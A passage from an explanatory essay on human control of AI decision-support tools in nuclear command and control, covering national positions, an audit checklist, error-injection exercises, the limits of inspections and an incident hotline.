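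The person also needs information beyond the tool's conclusion, especially any evidence against that conclusion and any options the tool left out. A president can't read raw sensor data, but can ask whether a working radar has failed to detect the reported missiles.

Understanding is harder to provide than information. The president doesn't need to know how machine learning works, but someone on the call has to know what the tool measured and how it tends to fail. In the search for Country X's aircraft, an adviser who knew only the tool's 90% figure would have lacked that understanding.

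Finally, the person needs real power to refuse. The American president has this power. A warning officer may have less of it if superiors always demand an explanation for disagreeing with the software but never for agreeing with it. The experiments on automation bias suggest that people may go along with a machine even without such pressure.

These requirements would be a problem for launch under attack with or without AI. On Blair's timings, a missile with a 15-minute flight leaves the president about two minutes to deliberate. If meaningful control takes longer than that, a human decision made in that time doesn't meet the requirements either. This may be one reason nuclear-armed states are cautious about the word "meaningful", although none has given it as the reason.

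Russia says it objects to the term "meaningful human control" because international law does not clearly define it. In comments to the UN in 2024, it called human control an important constraint and said that a human decision-maker is responsible for the use of force. But it opposed putting the term into international agreements, along with phrases such as "forms and degree of human involvement" and even "reliability" and "explainability". The objection has some merit, because nobody has agreed how many minutes or how much evidence would make control meaningful. Still, states can hardly agree on a definition if they may not discuss the forms and degrees of control. Su and colleagues report that some analysts think Russia wants to keep its options open in pursuit of a military advantage.

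The United States also avoids the term "in the loop" for conventional weapons. A 2023 Defense Department directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Supporters of this wording argue that "in the loop" wrongly suggests that a person steers a weapon all the way to its target. Britain says the right amount of human involvement depends on the weapon and the circumstances. Both countries have made stronger commitments on nuclear weapons.

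Some countries without nuclear weapons object to such promises for a different reason. Their officials have said in closed meetings that a promise of human control could make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. When the United States sought support for a political declaration on military AI in 2023, it left out the sentence on nuclear weapons because of such objections. The concern is understandable, since the promises do treat nuclear use as something a leader may decide. But omitting the sentence did not make nuclear use less acceptable, and it left the declaration without a rule against handing the decision to a machine.

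### A checklist for one's own system

A government doesn't need an international definition to examine its own system. It could start with six questions.

| Question | Good evidence | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| What may software never do? | A written list of prohibited functions | The list bans only an automatic launch |
| Can officers see a warning by another route? | Direct access to data that the tool has not processed | Every screen uses the same combined picture |
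| Could investigators reconstruct what people saw? | Saved screens, with times, sources and software versions | Only the final order is on record |
| Do people notice when the tool is wrong? | Results from exercises with hidden errors | Scores for speed alone |
| Who looks for ways the whole system could fail? | Regular fail-safe reviews by outsiders | The team that bought the tool reviews it |
| Who is responsible? | A named official for each tool, and an officer who can switch it off | A committee approved it and nobody can stop it |

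The list of prohibited functions should cover more than launching weapons. Software should not be able to start a launch order, change the targets after the president has approved them, declare the president unreachable and pass the authority to someone else, or permanently delete a warning. A ban on any use of AI would be simpler, but it would rule out tools that find a working communication link or flag a few airfields for an analyst to check.

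The American warning system of June 1980 would have only partly passed a check of human control. Officers could compare their screens with direct sensor data, but NORAD could not see what it was sending to those screens.

Records would have to cover the tool's inputs as well as its answers. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so investigators could not count on getting the same result by asking again. Leaders may resist keeping such records, as the Joint Chiefs did after Carter's 1977 exercise. Saving the tool's screens would be less intrusive than recording everything a president said, and would still show whether staff had seen a warning about missing data.

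Tests that use deliberately wrong outputs need to be frequent to prove much. If trainers hide 20 errors in separate exercises and the staff catch every one, the staff's true rate of missed errors could still be as high as about 15%, by the same statistical rule that applies to software tests. The staff would need to catch about 60 hidden errors without a miss to bring that limit down to 5%. No president will attend 60 exercises, but warning officers and planners could practice on short, separate tasks. Full conferences with a few hidden errors would test whether the right people speak up.

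A fail-safe review is a search for ways that an accident, a mistake or an intruder could lead to unintended nuclear use. The United States conducted one in 2022, according to Su and colleagues, who recommend that future reviews include failures of AI models and threats to information security. A useful review would trace a false report through the system. If a program wrongly identified a missile, for example, reviewers would check who saw the result, which other tools used it, and whether three advisers would each report the same error to the president as if it were separate evidence. They would need to repeat this after major software updates.

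Naming the responsible officials would prevent the common excuse that the computer made the mistake. The French defense ministry's ethics committee wants clear chains of responsibility for command, control and execution, whatever an AI system does. Pakistan has proposed that each country have a way to investigate problems with autonomous weapons and provide redress. Redress would mean very little after a mistaken nuclear strike, so officials should have to accept responsibility in writing before anyone connects the tool.

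### Audits at home and inspections abroad

Auditors inside a government could check most of this. They can get security clearances, watch exercises, read the code and interview officers. Congress has some experience with such checks, since Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the false alarms of 1980. Su and colleagues suggest holding AI for nuclear systems to higher standards, much as the European Union's AI Act does for risky civilian uses. They expect much of the work to happen within each country or in its dealings with contractors. A contract could, for example, forbid a company from changing a model until the military has tested the new version.

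A weakness of domestic audits is that the public would have to trust secret findings. A defense department could also choose friendly reviewers or ignore critical ones. Publishing the audit questions, the number of tests and the number of unsolved problems would help without revealing how the system works.

Foreign inspectors would face much harder problems. They can count missile silos in satellite images, but those images don't show what software a command center runs. To check how a tool filters warnings, inspectors would need to learn what it filters out, which its owner would want to hide from a possible attacker. The owner could also install different software after the inspectors left. Even if they found nothing wrong with one program, they couldn't be sure there wasn't another somewhere else.

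A country could let foreign visitors watch an officer turn a key required for launch. The visitors would still not know whether the missiles could launch without the key, or whether the officer would have ten seconds or ten minutes to think in a real crisis. Meaningful control depends largely on training and habits, which no inspection of equipment can reveal.

Some related limits would be easier to check. Su and colleagues discuss renouncing or limiting AI in certain weapons, and cite the spread of drones and uncrewed submarines in the war in Ukraine as a reason to act. A ban on nuclear-armed drones, for example, would cover physical objects that satellites or inspectors might find, though it would still be difficult to prove that a particular drone could not carry a nuclear warhead.

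The political conditions for inspections are also poor. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired earlier in 2026. The summary of the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for security agreements that turn the broad principle into "operational safeguards". Such agreements would be an improvement, but other countries would mostly have to take the owner's word that the safeguards in the software existed.

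### What declarations, talks and hotlines could still do

An enemy has little reason to trust an unverified declaration. Some experts cited by Su and colleagues say that without benchmarks and a supporting framework, the current commitments are "little more than an illusion of safety." This seems too harsh for the American promises, which have some effect at home. A senator can ask STRATCOM which actions it considers "critical to informing" the president, and an officer who objects to a new tool can quote the government's own policy. There is much less to quote in the Biden–Xi statement, because it does not mention tools that advise.

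Governments could make clearer declarations without revealing how their systems work. Each could state that a person must order every launch, that silence never counts as approval, and that officers can always see warning data by a second route. Refusing to make even the first statement could suggest to other governments that a state might not require a human order for every launch.

Officials could then discuss the unclear cases. In May, CNAS (2026), a Washington research institute, urged Trump to reaffirm human control and move discussions of AI in nuclear operations to the working level, where experts could deal with the details. American and Chinese officials could compare their answers to the four cases above without describing any real system. They might find that they define nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) differently. According to Su and colleagues, the Chinese term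 refers mainly to software for command and control, while the American one also covers the infrastructure for monitoring, planning and directing forces. An agreement on "AI in NC3" could therefore give the two sides different obligations without either noticing.

Unofficial talks can help prepare for official ones. Chinese and American experts have discussed how spying on nuclear command networks, attacks on systems with both civilian and military uses, and interference by outsiders could set off a crisis. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, written by an American and a Chinese author, suggests steps that the two countries could take. Such experts can speak more freely than officials, but they may know little about the secret systems and can't commit their governments. Governments have cooperated before on nuclear safety devices, including coded locks that prevent anyone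 from arming a weapon without authorization. They might also be able to share a method for testing AI tools, as long as they didn't have to share the tools themselves.

The United States and China announced the most practical new step in September 2026, after a summit in Washington. They agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. The Chinese statement gave few details.

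Suppose an American tool wrongly identifies a Chinese space launch as an attack, and bomber crews start their engines. China notices the activity and wonders whether the United States is about to strike. An American officer could call to explain the mistake and say that the crews were standing down. A quick, honest call could reassure China more than any declaration, because China could check it by watching whether the bombers stayed on the ground.

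The call would have to reach someone who could act on it. Norway's notice of its 1995 rocket launch apparently did not. The two governments would need to practice the call with their duty officers and agree on who could wake a leader. They would also have to accept some embarrassment, since reporting a false alarm means admitting a fault in the warning system.

Restricting the channel to AI incidents could defeat its purpose. An officer with ten minutes to prevent a misunderstanding wouldn't know whether the fault was in a machine-learning model, an old computer or a chip like the one that failed in 1980. The officer should be able to use the channel in any of these cases.
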